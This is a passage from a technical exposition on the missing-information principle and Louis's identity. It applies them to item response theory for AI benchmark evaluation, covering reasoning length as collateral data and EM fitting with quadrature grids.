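Differentiate with respect to $\psi$. The left side gives the complete-data score, $S_c$. The first term on the right gives the observed-data score, $S$, and the second gives the score of the unseen data once $x$ is known. At the true parameter value this last score averages zero for every fixed $x$, for the same reason that any score does. Averaging both sides over $z$ given $x$ therefore leaves

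$$S(\psi)=E[S_c(\psi)\mid x].$$

The observed-data score is the average of the complete-data score over everything that the unseen data might have been.

The two scores on the right are uncorrelated, because the second averages zero whatever $x$ is, so their variances add. The variance of a score is a Fisher information, and hence

$$I_c(\psi)=I(\psi)+I_m(\psi),\qquad I_m(\psi)=E\big[\operatorname{Var}(S_c\mid x)\big].$$

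Here $I_c$ is the complete-data information, $I$ the observed-data information and $I_m$ the missing information, which Orchard and Woodbury call the lost information. Since $I_m$ is an average of variances, it can't be negative. With several parameters, the three quantities are matrices and the same equation holds. The derivation needs the regularity conditions of the Cramér–Rao bound, mainly that we can swap the order of differentiation and averaging.

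### Louis's identity

The principle concerns averages over all the data that might have occurred. In 1982 the statistician Thomas Louis gave a version for the data actually in hand:

$$-\frac{d^2}{d\psi^2}\log p(x;\psi)=E\!\left[-\frac{d^2}{d\psi^2}\log p(x,z;\psi)\,\Big|\,x\right]-\operatorname{Var}[S_c(\psi)\mid x].$$

The left side is the curvature of the observed-data log-likelihood with the sign reversed. The first term on the right is the complete-data curvature, averaged over the unseen data. The missing information is the conditional variance of the complete-data score.

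Ruth gives the full proof, which starts from the identity $(\log p)''=p''/p-(p'/p)^2$. For the observed data, $p'/p$ is the score, which equals $E[S_c\mid x]$. The observed-data ratio $p''/p$ is the conditional average of the complete-data ratio, which equals the second derivative of $\log p(x,z;\psi)$ plus $S_c^2$. Substituting these into the identity shows that the second derivative of the observed-data log-likelihood is the conditional average of the complete-data second derivative plus $E[S_c^2\mid x]-E[S_c\mid x]^2$, the conditional variance of $S_c$. At the maximum-likelihood estimate the observed-data score is zero, so this variance reduces to $E[S_c^2\mid x]$.

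Every term on the right side of the identity comes from the complete-data log-likelihood, which is often simple even when the observed-data likelihood is an awkward integral. The EM algorithm, a standard way of fitting models with unseen data, relies on the same kind of conditional averages. The identity also helps with new models. *A Latent-Variable Formulation of the Poisson Canonical Polyadic Tensor Model* (Llosa-Vite, Dunlavy and colleagues, 2025) derives the Fisher information for a model of many-dimensional tables of counts by treating each count as the sum of several smaller, unobserved counts.

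### Bounds from complete data

If an evaluator calculates the Cramér–Rao bound as if the unseen data $z$ were available, the resulting bound, $1/I_c$, is still valid. Someone with both $x$ and $z$ could ignore $z$ and use any estimator based only on $x$, so the variance of such an estimator can't fall below $1/I_c$. But this bound is too optimistic, because the observed data impose the stricter limit $1/I$. Orchard and Woodbury prove the matrix version, which covers every parameter and every weighted sum of parameters.

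The fraction of missing information is $f=I_m/I_c$. The smallest possible variance from the observed data is $1/(1-f)$ times the complete-data bound. With half the information missing, the smallest possible standard error is 1.41 times its complete-data value, and with 90% missing it is 3.16 times. In the blood-group sample, comparing the variances gives a missing fraction of about 19% for variant A and 8% for variant B.

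The fraction of missing information has no meaning until the analyst specifies the complete data and how they relate to the observed data. Nicolae, Meng and Kong (2008) make this point about genetic studies in *Quantifying the Fraction of Missing Information for Hypothesis Testing*. They also warn that a procedure that uses data poorly can become less precise when given more data.

The missing-information principle describes the information in the data, but an estimator may not use all of it. An ability estimate based on the raw percentage of tasks passed can waste much of it. Suppose 20 tasks have discrimination 2 and difficulty equal to a system's ability. Inverting the expected percentage gives an ability estimate with a standard error of about 0.22. Adding 80 tasks of the same difficulty but discrimination 0.1 raises the Fisher information slightly, from 20 to 20.2, yet nearly doubles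 the standard error of this estimate, to 0.42, because the new tasks add mostly noise to the total number passed.

### The margin behind a pass or failure

When the target is one system's ability, part of what is missing lies behind each result. Suppose that every attempt at task $j$ produces a margin

$$y_j=a_j(\theta-b_j)+\varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is normal noise with variance 1, and that the system passes if the margin is above zero. The probability of a pass is then $\Phi(\eta_j)$, where $\eta_j=a_j(\theta-b_j)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probit response model, whose curve has almost the same shape as the logistic one.

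If the evaluator could see the margin, its score would be $a_j(y_j-\eta_j)$, with variance $a_j^2$. The task would supply $a_j^2$ units of information however easy or hard it was. The pass or failure alone supplies

$$I_j(\theta)=\frac{a_j^2\,\phi(\eta_j)^2}{\Phi(\eta_j)\,[1-\Phi(\eta_j)]},$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. When difficulty equals ability, this comes to $2a_j^2/\pi$, or 64% of $a_j^2$, so 36% is missing.

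Louis's identity shows how the loss depends on the result. The missing information is $a_j^2$ times the variance left in the margin once the evaluator knows the margin's sign. The table gives the percentage of information lost for a task with discrimination 1.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a pass | Lost after a pass | Lost after a failure | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
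| 1 | 0.84 | 63% | 20% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 89% | 11% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 98.7% | 7% | 98.5% |

A pass on a task two units too easy gives almost no information about the size of the margin. A failure on the same task places the margin just below zero, because a large negative value would be even rarer. A failure therefore retains most of the information, but it happens only about 2% of the time.

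The logistic response model also assumes an underlying margin, but with logistic instead of normal noise. Observing that margin would provide $a_j^2/3$ units of information. The pass/fail result on a task matched to the system's ability provides $a_j^2/4$, so the missing fraction is 25% instead of 36%. The fraction therefore depends on the assumed distribution of the margin, which nobody has observed. Passes and failures hardly distinguish the two response models, so we can't use them to tell which fraction is right.

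For the 100-task test, seeing the logistic margins would supply 33.3 units of information at every ability.

| Ability | Information from results | Missing fraction | Smallest standard error with margins | Smallest standard error from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.06 | 49% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 12.29 | 63% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.54 | 89% | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 98% | 0.17 | 1.34 |

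At ability 6, the complete-data bound is a correct lower limit on the error but almost eight times too small as an estimate of it. The table also suggests that, besides writing harder tasks, evaluators could test strong systems by keeping a finer record of each attempt, provided that record followed the margin closely. For language models, one candidate is the probability that the system assigned to the correct answer, which evaluators sometimes have.

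### Tasks that a system never attempted

Blank cells in a response matrix are missing data in the everyday sense. Suppose the evaluator knows the task difficulties and, given ability, whether a cell is blank is unrelated to what its result would have been. Then the missing information about ability is the information the unattempted tasks would have supplied, and the likelihood of the remaining results needs no correction.

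Filling in missing results can't restore that information. Orchard and Woodbury show this for linear models, where analysts fill gaps with predicted values to keep the arithmetic simple. The estimates are correct, but the analyst has to correct the variances afterwards. Nicolae and colleagues calculate the error for a plain pass rate. If only a fraction $r$ of the results exist and the analyst fills in the rest with the observed average and treats them as real, the usual test statistic is $1/\sqrt r$ times too large. Some older systems in the LiveCodeBench matrix attempted 713 of its 1,055 problems. Filling their gaps this way would inflate the statistic by 22%, even if the missing problems were a random selection.

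### Abilities as missing data

For a task's difficulty or discrimination, the missing data are the abilities of the systems that attempted it. Abilities are parameters in the likelihood of a single row, but they can also be treated as data because the analyst can define the complete data in whatever way suits the problem. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), who gave the EM algorithm its general form, allow complete data to include "what are traditionally called parameters".

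Mislevy and Sheehan (1989) brought the principle into item response theory in *Information Matrices in Latent-Variable Models*. In their version, the information about a response model's parameters can't exceed what the analyst would have by observing the abilities directly, and the difference is the missing information.

Suppose systems whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution attempt a task with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. If the analyst knew each system's ability, each system would supply 0.207 units of information about the task's difficulty on average. If the analyst knows only the ability distribution and the results on this task, each system supplies 0.171 units, so 17% of the information is missing. If every system also takes the 100-task test, whose difficulties the analyst knows, those results fix most abilities to within about 0.24, and the missing fraction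 falls to about 1%.

By symmetry, half the population passes a task of difficulty 0 whatever its discrimination. Results on that task alone therefore contain no information about its discrimination, and the missing fraction is 100%. Results on other tasks supply the information by showing which systems are strong, and so whether strong systems pass this task more often than weak ones.

### The mean ability of a population

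An evaluator may care about the average of a group of systems, such as all those released in one year, more than about any one of them. Suppose the group's abilities are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that a test measures each ability with independent normal error of known variance $s^2$. For $N$ systems, the information about $\mu$ would be $N/\sigma^2$ if the abilities were visible. The estimates vary around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2+s^2$, so they supply $N/(\sigma^2+s^2)$. The missing fraction is

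$$f=1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}=\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

The conditional variance of the complete-data score, $\sum(\theta_i-\mu)/\sigma^2$, gives the same answer. Conditional on its estimate, a system's ability has variance $\sigma^2s^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$. Summing over the $N$ systems and dividing by $\sigma^4$ gives missing information of $Ns^2/[\sigma^2(\sigma^2+s^2)]$, which is the fraction $f$ of $N/\sigma^2$.

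Mislevy (2013), in *On the Proportion of Missing Data in Classical Test Theory*, connects this fraction to reliability, a much older quantity. Psychometricians define the reliability of a test as the share of the variance in its measurements that comes from real differences between examinees, here $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$. The missing fraction for the population mean is one minus the reliability. Each ability is only partly missing, because the answers give some information about it.

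With $\sigma^2=1$, the measurement error of 0.24 that the 100-task test allows at ability 0 gives a missing fraction of 5.5%. The error of 1.34 at ability 6 gives 64%, but this figure is only a guide because estimates at that ability are far from normally distributed. Measuring 100 systems with the larger error estimates the group's mean ability about as precisely as knowing the exact abilities of 36 systems.

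The formula also shows when a longer test is worthwhile. At the smaller error, doubling the number of tasks would cut the variance of the estimated mean by less than 3%, whereas doubling the number of systems would halve it. At the larger error, doubling the tasks would cut the variance by about a third. The calculation assumes that the systems are independent draws from the population, but many language models are variants of a common base model.

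The spread of abilities is harder to estimate than their mean. For the variance $\sigma^2$, the complete-data information is $N/(2\sigma^4)$ and the observed-data information is $N/[2(\sigma^2+s^2)^2]$, so the missing fraction is one minus the square of the reliability. This fraction is 11% at the smaller error and 87% at the larger one. The same results can therefore give a good estimate of a group's average ability but a poor estimate of its spread.

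### Collateral information

Some of the missing information can come from outside the test, from facts about examinees that psychometricians call collateral information. Mislevy and Sheehan asked how much of the missing information these facts can recover. An earlier version of their paper, *The Information Matrix in Latent-Variable Models* (1988), illustrates the answer with data from the US armed services' aptitude tests. For an AI system, comparable facts might be its release date, its size or the computing power used to train it.

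Suppose a collateral variable has correlation $\rho$ with ability, and both are normal. Among systems with the same value of the variable, the variance of ability is $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$ instead of $\sigma^2$. Knowing the variable therefore raises the evaluator's information about ability before the test from $1/\sigma^2$ to $1/[\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)]$. With $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, it rises from 1 to 2.78.

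This collateral variable helps more when the test leaves more unknown about ability. It lowers the posterior standard deviation of ability from 0.80 to 0.55 when the test supplies 0.56 units of information, but only from 0.235 to 0.225 when the test supplies 17.06 units.

Better knowledge of abilities also improves estimates of task parameters. Mislevy (1986), in *Exploiting Auxiliary Information About Examinees in the Estimation of Item Parameters IRT*, expected variables such as age, courses taken and years of schooling to add about as much precision to item parameters as two to six more item responses. In a logistic response model, such a variable would add that much precision to the estimate of a single ability if its correlation with ability were about 0.6 to 0.8, assuming the extra responses were to well-matched tasks of discrimination 1.

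Mislevy and Sheehan (1989), in *The Role of Collateral Information about Examinees in Item Parameter Estimation*, distinguish cases where collateral information improves precision from cases where correct inference requires it. AI evaluation could easily produce the second kind. Suppose newer systems take mostly harder tasks and share only a few tasks with older systems. An analyst who treats all the systems as draws from one population will underestimate how hard the harder tasks are, because some of the newer systems' strength will be attributed to the tasks being easier. Adding release date to the response model lets the two generations have different average abilities, which the shared tasks can then determine.

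Collateral information describes groups, so it can mislead about an individual. A small system that is unusually capable for its size gets a lower ability estimate when the response model includes size. Including size reduces average error across the population, but the lower estimate would be hard to defend in a league table or a safety decision about that system.

### Reasoning length as extra data

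In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for the extra information in the length of a system's reasoning. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and the method uses its length as psychometricians use an examinee's response time. The model gives each system an ability $\theta$, which determines passes and failures through a probit curve, and a speed $\tau$, which determines length. The logarithm of the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) on task $j$ is normal with mean $\omega_j-c_j\tau$, so a faster system writes less. Ability and speed have a correlation $\rho$ across systems, which the method estimates from the data.

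Length never enters the formula for passing a task. It affects the ability estimate only through the correlation. Xu and colleagues give the precision of the estimate on a long test as

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}+\sum_{j}\frac{a_j^2\,\phi(\eta_j)^2}{\Phi(\eta_j)[1-\Phi(\eta_j)]}.$$

The first term is the collateral information from speed, in a population whose abilities have variance 1. The sum is the probit information from the passes and failures. The formula treats speed as known exactly, but this makes little difference on a test of reasonable length. In a simulation with 50 tasks, $\rho=-0.8$ and typical values for the other parameters, including the uncertainty in speed would lower the first term only from 2.78 to about 2.68.

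The first term doesn't grow with the number of tasks. At a correlation of −0.8, length adds at most 1.78 units of information about one system's ability, about as much as three well-matched tasks of discrimination 1. The method should therefore help most on short tests and for systems whose results provide little information about their ability.

To test it on real data, Xu and colleagues ran more than 80 open models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems: MATH500, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. They used prompts with and without a worked example, and treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate system. Removing the systems that answered nothing correctly left 138. On all four sets, systems with higher estimated ability wrote longer chains of thought, and the correlation was stronger on the harder sets.

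They then compared the joint response model with an ordinary probit response model fitted to the same passes and failures. For the main comparison, they combined the three smaller sets into 100 questions and calibrated them on 100 systems. They estimated the abilities of the remaining systems from four-fifths of the questions and predicted the results on the rest. The mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual 0 or 1, was 0.183 for the joint model, which uses length, and 0.269 for the probit model. The joint model's error was lower in all five rounds, by between 0.013 and 0.156.

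This is the most direct evidence for the method, because it uses results that were not used in the fit. However, the evidence relies on absolute error, which favors overconfident forecasts. If a system has a 70% chance of passing, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.30. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more extreme predictions.

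The method also seems to help with calibration, where the abilities are the missing data. Xu and colleagues calibrated 100 MATH500 questions on subsets of the systems and compared the estimates with those from the full set of 140. With only 50 systems, the ordinary response model's estimates were unusable, with distances from the full-set values of 28.8 for the discriminations and 18.6 for the difficulty parameters. Including length reduced these distances to 3.9 and 2.3. But the ordinary model did slightly better with 75 systems, and the two models were close with 100 or more. Better calibration probably accounts for part of the gain in prediction, since the extra information about each ability is worth only a few tasks.

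A third comparison provides weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues split MATH500 into five sets of 100 questions and estimated each system's ability from each set. Including response length lowered the total variance of the estimates by 14%. But a system that writes long responses on one set tends to do so on the others, so using length would make the estimates more consistent even if length had nothing to do with ability.

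On AIME25, without a worked example in the prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 solved 15 problems with an average of 5,168 reasoning tokens, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 solved 14 with an average of 5,922. The ordinary response model ranks the Thinking system higher, but the joint model reverses their order. Longer reasoning doesn't always lead to a higher ranking. Qwen3-32B also solved 14 problems, with an average of 8,333 tokens, but still ranked below both systems.

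The method assumes that one correlation between ability and speed holds for every system. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some systems reason at great length on hard problems and still get them wrong, and they suggest modelling correct and incorrect answers separately. If a developer trained a system to reach the same answers in fewer tokens, a response model calibrated on these 138 systems would lower the system's ability estimate, even though it solved just as many problems.

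## Fitting by marginal likelihood and quadrature

An evaluator who knows the difficulty and discrimination of every task can estimate a system's ability from its results. But someone must first estimate these task parameters from the results of systems whose abilities are also unknown. The most direct method is joint maximum likelihood, which treats every ability and every task parameter as a fixed unknown and chooses the values that make the whole response matrix most probable.

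### Why joint estimation can be inconsistent

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. In 1948 Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed that joint maximum likelihood can be inconsistent when the number of unknowns grows with the data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* explains why this happens in response models. Each additional system supplies more results, but it also adds an unknown ability that only its own results help to estimate. If the number of tasks stays fixed, the errors in the ability estimates do not shrink as systems are added, and they distort the difficulty estimates.

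The error from joint estimation can be calculated exactly for a test of two tasks. Suppose many systems attempt both tasks under the one-parameter response model, with difficulties $b_1$ and $b_2$. Systems that pass both or neither provide no information about the difference in difficulty. Among systems that pass exactly one, the share that passed the first task is $1/(1+e^{-(b_2-b_1)})$, whatever their abilities. Joint estimation gives all of these systems the ability $(b_1+b_2)/2$, so their fitted chance of passing the first task is $1/(1+e^{-(b_2-b_1)/2})$. To match the observed share, the estimated difference has to be twice the true difference. If the true difference is 1, the estimate converges to 2 as more systems are added.

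del Pino, San Martín and colleagues, in *On the Relationships Between Sum Score Based Estimation and Joint Maximum Likelihood*, credit the two-task result to the statistician Erling Andersen. Ghosh (1995), in *Inconsistent maximum likelihood estimators for the Rasch model*, extended it to any fixed number of tasks. Andersen also suggested a practical correction, which is to multiply the estimated difficulties by $(k-1)/k$ for a test of $k$ tasks. This halves the estimates when there are two tasks and lowers them by 1% when there are 100.

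Stanford AIMS Lab therefore considers joint estimation adequate for benchmarks with more than 100 tasks. This judgment is reasonable for the difficulties, but AI data often have many tasks and few systems, which creates the same problem for the abilities. The one-parameter response model treats abilities and difficulties symmetrically, so joint estimation from two systems makes the estimated difference between their abilities twice the true difference, even if they attempt a million tasks. For the 48 systems in the MMLU-Pro matrix, the correction is only about 2%. The two-parameter version has no simple correction, and each task adds two unknowns instead of one.

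In the one-parameter version, an analyst can remove the abilities by conditioning on the number of tasks each system passed. With two tasks, the analyst uses the observed share directly, which gives the right difference. The method doesn't work when discriminations are unknown, because the number of passes then doesn't contain all the information about ability.

### The marginal likelihood

Marginal maximum likelihood removes the abilities by averaging over them. It treats the systems as random draws from a population whose abilities have density $g(\theta)$, usually a standard normal curve. Let $x_{ij}$ be system $i$'s result on task $j$, and let $L_i(\theta)$ be the likelihood of its whole row at ability $\theta$. The probability of the row is then

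$$M_i=\int L_i(\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The marginal likelihood of the response matrix is the product of $M_i$ over all systems. It depends only on the task parameters, whose number stays the same as systems are added. The estimates are therefore consistent as the number of systems grows, provided the response model and $g$ are correct. A standard normal $g$ also sets the zero and unit of the ability scale.

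The integral has no simple formula, so software replaces it with a weighted sum over a grid of abilities $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$:

$$M_i\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,L_i(\theta_k).$$

Quadrature approximates an integral by a weighted sum over grid points. The points can be evenly spaced, with weights proportional to the density. Gauss–Hermite quadrature uses points and weights for which, under a normal density, $K$ points give the exact integral of any polynomial up to degree $2K-1$. For the standard normal, the three-point rule has points at 0, with weight 2/3, and at $\pm\sqrt3$, with weight 1/6 each.

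The system from the first section attempted three tasks of discrimination 1, at difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and failed only the hardest.

| Ability | Weight | Likelihood of the row | Weight × likelihood | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.73 | 1/6 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 0.267 | 0.178 | 0.78 |
| 1.73 | 1/6 | 0.259 | 0.043 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.229 | 1 |

The exact integral is 0.2275, so three points give an error of less than 1%. The last column shows each product divided by the total, which is the probability that the system has each of the three abilities, given its results.

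### Bock and Aitkin's EM algorithm

In 1970 R. Darrell Bock and Marcus Lieberman maximized the marginal likelihood directly. Their method required a sum over every possible pattern of passes and failures (An and Yung, *Newton-Type Algorithms for the Estimation of Item Response Theory Model*), and a test of 100 tasks has about $10^{30}$ patterns. Bock and Aitkin's *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Item Parameters* (1981) made the approach practical with an EM algorithm that treats the abilities as missing data. The algorithm starts from a guess at the task parameters and repeats the following steps.

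1. For each system, calculate the posterior weight of each grid point, $h_{ik}=w_kL_i(\theta_k)/\sum_m w_mL_i(\theta_m)$.
2. For each task, add up these weights to get the expected number of attempts at each grid point, $n_{jk}=\sum_i h_{ik}$, and the expected number of passes, $r_{jk}=\sum_i x_{ij}h_{ik}$. Only systems that attempted the task enter the sums.
3. For each task separately, choose the difficulty and discrimination that maximize $\sum_k\{r_{jk}\log P_j(\theta_k)+(n_{jk}-r_{jk})\log[1-P_j(\theta_k)]\}$.
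4. Return to the first step with the new task parameters, and stop when they no longer change.

The third step fits an ordinary logistic regression to each task, as if $n_{jk}$ systems with known ability $\theta_k$ had attempted it and $r_{jk}$ had passed. This replaces one large problem over all the task parameters with a two-parameter problem for each task. The marginal likelihood never falls from one round to the next, although the algorithm may stop at a local maximum.

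Suppose two systems have the results in the table above and a third passes only the easiest task. The third system's posterior weights are 0.19, 0.78 and 0.03, the same numbers in reverse order. For the middle task, which the first two systems passed, the expected counts are as follows.

| Ability | Expected attempts | Expected passes | Share passed | Current curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.73 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
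| 0 | 2.33 | 1.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.73 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | | |

A logistic curve with discrimination 1 and difficulty −0.69 goes through all three shares, so the estimate of the task's difficulty falls from 0 to −0.69. In the next round, passing this easier task is weaker evidence of high ability, so the posterior weights move toward lower abilities. The other two tasks have no finite difficulty estimates, because all three systems passed one and failed the other. Real calibrations need more systems or priors on the task parameters.

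The grid weights can also be estimated, which lets the data determine the shape of the ability distribution. Woodruff and Hanson (1996), in *Estimation of Item Response Models Using the EM Algorithm for Finite Mixtures*, treat the grid as the actual set of possible abilities, so the sums are exact. After each round, a grid point's new weight is the average of its posterior weights over all systems.

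EM can be slow. Near the solution, each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly the largest fraction of missing information. If that fraction is 0.9, cutting the error tenfold takes about 22 rounds. If it is 0.99, it takes about 230. An and Yung warn that tiny changes between rounds may therefore indicate slow progress rather than convergence. They also note that EM does not produce standard errors, which require a separate calculation.

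Joint estimation gives each system a single ability, whereas EM spreads each system over the grid of abilities according to the posterior weights. A compromise called hard EM keeps only the most probable ability. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses hard EM to grade language-model answers against lists of criteria during training. On one data set, it ranked passes above failures slightly more reliably than the full posterior did, so an inconsistent calibration can still predict results well. Nguyen and Fithian fitted METR's data with ordinary EM and quadrature.

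### Grids that are too coarse

A long test needs a fine grid because its posterior is narrow. The safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed contain more than 5,000 questions. The 100-task test supplies 17.06 units of information at ability 0, so 5,000 tasks in the same mix would supply 853. Adding one unit from a standard normal prior gives a posterior standard deviation of about 0.034. A grid of 61 evenly spaced points from −4 to 4 has gaps of 0.13, nearly four times that standard deviation.

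The calculated precision then depends on where the system's ability falls between the grid points. If the posterior peaks exactly at a point, the points on either side get only about 0.05% of the weight each, and the calculated standard deviation is 0.004, about one-eighth of the correct value. If the peak is halfway between two points, they share the weight equally and the calculated standard deviation is 0.067, twice the correct value. If the peak is a quarter of the way from one point to the next, 0.033 past the first, the grid puts the posterior mean only 0.003 past it, an error almost as large as the true posterior standard deviation.

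A coarse grid also leads to an underestimate of the missing information, which in Louis's identity is the variance of the complete-data score over the unseen abilities. When nearly all the weight is on one grid point, the computed variance is close to zero, as if the ability were known. The marginal likelihood is also wrong, because the grid sum is 1.56 times the true integral when the peak is at a grid point and 0.47 times the integral when the peak is halfway between two. Maximizing this sum can favor task parameters that move the peaks onto grid points.

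If the gaps between grid points are no wider than two posterior standard deviations, the likelihood is accurate to about 1.5% and the calculated standard deviation to about 7%. The 61-point grid meets this condition for up to about 1,300 tasks in this mix. *A Modified Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Accelerating Item Response Theory Model Estimation* (Feng, 2025) uses 121 points from −6 to 6 by default. With 5,000 tasks, this grid could still halve the standard deviation. A fixed Gauss–Hermite rule with 61 points is even less accurate because its central points are about 0.4 apart.

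### Adaptive quadrature and the Laplace approximation

Adaptive quadrature gives each system its own grid. For system $i$, the software finds the ability $\hat\theta_i$ at which $L_i(\theta)g(\theta)$ is highest. It then calculates a width $\tau_i=1/\sqrt{c_i}$, where $c_i$ is the curvature of the logarithm at the peak with the sign reversed. The Gauss–Hermite nodes $z_k$ move to $\theta_{ik}=\hat\theta_i+\tau_iz_k$, and the integral becomes

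$$M_i\approx\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau_i\sum_k w_k\,e^{z_k^2/2}\,L_i(\theta_{ik})\,g(\theta_{ik}).$$

For the system with three results, the peak is at 0.30 and the width is 0.78. Three adaptive points at −1.05, 0.30 and 1.66 give 0.2275, which is correct to four decimal places. On the 5,000-task test, the points would be only 0.06 apart. But the software has to find every system's peak again whenever the task parameters change, and systems with different grids can't share one set of expected counts.

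With a single node at the peak, the formula becomes the Laplace approximation, $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau_i\,L_i(\hat\theta_i)\,g(\hat\theta_i)$. In the example it gives 0.2256, which is 0.9% too low. Because it replaces the posterior with a normal curve, it is generally more accurate with more tasks and less reliable for a perfect or nearly perfect record, where the posterior is lopsided.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) applies the same idea to a neural network. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the network, PSN-IRT, which estimates each system's ability and four parameters for each task but gives no measure of uncertainty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a normal distribution around the weights of its final layers. This gives an interval for each system's ability and the probability that one system is more able than another. The intervals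 come from the curvature at one solution, so they don't account for very different solutions that might fit about as well.

### Several abilities

A response model with $D$ abilities per system requires a $D$-dimensional integral, and a fixed grid with $K$ points per ability has $K^D$ points. With 61 points per ability, the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found would need about 227,000 points, and five abilities would need about 845 million. Adaptive quadrature with three points per ability needs 27 points for three abilities and 243 for five. The Laplace approximation needs one point for any $D$, but it has to find a peak in $D$ dimensions and calculate a matrix of curvatures.

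Analysts often use other methods when there are many abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long sequence of random parameter values whose distribution approaches the posterior. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) notes that the computation MCMC requires grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns, which is a serious obstacle with millions of results. Variational inference is faster because it approximates the posterior with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions. Its accuracy depends on how closely that family can match the posterior.

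### Few systems and many tasks

Jiang and colleagues compared four fitting tools on simulated data, where the true abilities and task parameters are known. The tools were marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator of the same type as PSN-IRT. To make the simulations realistic, they took task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, then generated response matrices under three common response models. Across 18,000 conditions, they examined whether each tool could finish and how reliable its results were for system rankings, predicted performance and task characteristics.

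None of the four tools worked well in every setting. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable rankings and task parameters when there were few systems or when abilities were not normally distributed. Frontier AI evaluation often combines large benchmarks with few systems and non-normal abilities, so an analyst who switches to a faster tool because the classical one won't finish may get unreliable results.

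The first problem occurs with real data. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted the results of 2,211 systems on six benchmarks. The standard EM package, mirt, converged on the two benchmarks with 541 and 756 tasks but failed to converge on the four with more than 1,000. Qu and colleagues attribute the failures to ill-conditioned data, such as tasks that almost every system passes or fails. In their simulations, a variational package was much less accurate than the other methods. Their own algorithm was at least 41 times faster than the next fastest method on every benchmark. It estimates abilities and task parameters jointly, which introduces bias, but the bias should be small with this many systems and tasks.

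A common rule is to use at least 200 examinees when fitting the two-parameter response model. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites this rule after an attempt with only 15 language models. That fit had not converged after two million evaluations of the objective function. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and its difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2. The one-parameter version did converge, and it ranked the language models in the same order as their raw results.

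The table shows the smallest standard error, calculated from the Fisher information, that an estimate of a task's difficulty could have if the evaluator knew every system's ability and the task's discrimination. The discrimination is 1, and abilities follow a standard normal distribution.

| Systems | Task of difficulty 0 | Task of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.57 | 1.06 |
| 48 (MMLU-Pro matrix) | 0.32 | 0.59 |
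| 134 (SWE-bench Verified matrix) | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 2,211 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Real calibrations are less precise, since the abilities and discriminations are also unknown. The hardest tasks have the largest errors because few systems are strong enough to provide information about them. These tasks also matter most for measuring a frontier system, so part of their error carries over into its ability estimate.

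Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that running the same systems again can reduce the noise in each result but doesn't create new independent examinees, so it is a poor substitute for adding new systems. They suggest using the probability a system assigned to the correct answer where it is available, and passes and failures for the other systems. In their simulations, adding systems with known probabilities improved calibration more than adding systems with only passes and failures. But adding noisier pass-or-fail data to precise probability data could increase the error when every observation had equal weight. The simulations assumed that both kinds of data have the same expected value. This may not hold for a system that reasons before answering, because the probability it immediately assigns to the correct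 option can differ from its chance of finally choosing it.

Priors on the task parameters also help when there are few systems. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a hierarchical response model that pulls each task's difficulty toward the average for its benchmark, most strongly when the data provide little information about the task. This stabilizes the estimates but biases those for unusually hard tasks toward the average.

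### A wrong ability distribution

Marginal likelihood relies on the assumed ability distribution, and a normal curve often describes even human examinees poorly. In *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, Lee (2026) fitted 504 data sets, each with at least 500 examinees, once with a normal distribution and once with a distribution estimated on a grid. In more than half of the data sets, the two fits differed by at least 10 percentage points in the share of examinees below some ability level, and in nearly a fifth they differed by at least 20. AI systems may depart further from normality, for example if many small open models form one cluster and a few frontier systems form another.

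The formula for the information about one system at a given ability does not include the ability distribution, so an error in the distribution affects that information only through the calibrated task parameters. The error can also affect averages over the population, but often only slightly. For example, if 80% of systems have ability −0.5 and 20% have ability 2, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The 100-task test then supplies 15.9 units of information on average, compared with about 16 for a standard normal population. Lee similarly found that reliability usually changed little when the task parameters stayed fixed, but that refitting them as well caused larger changes in some data sets.

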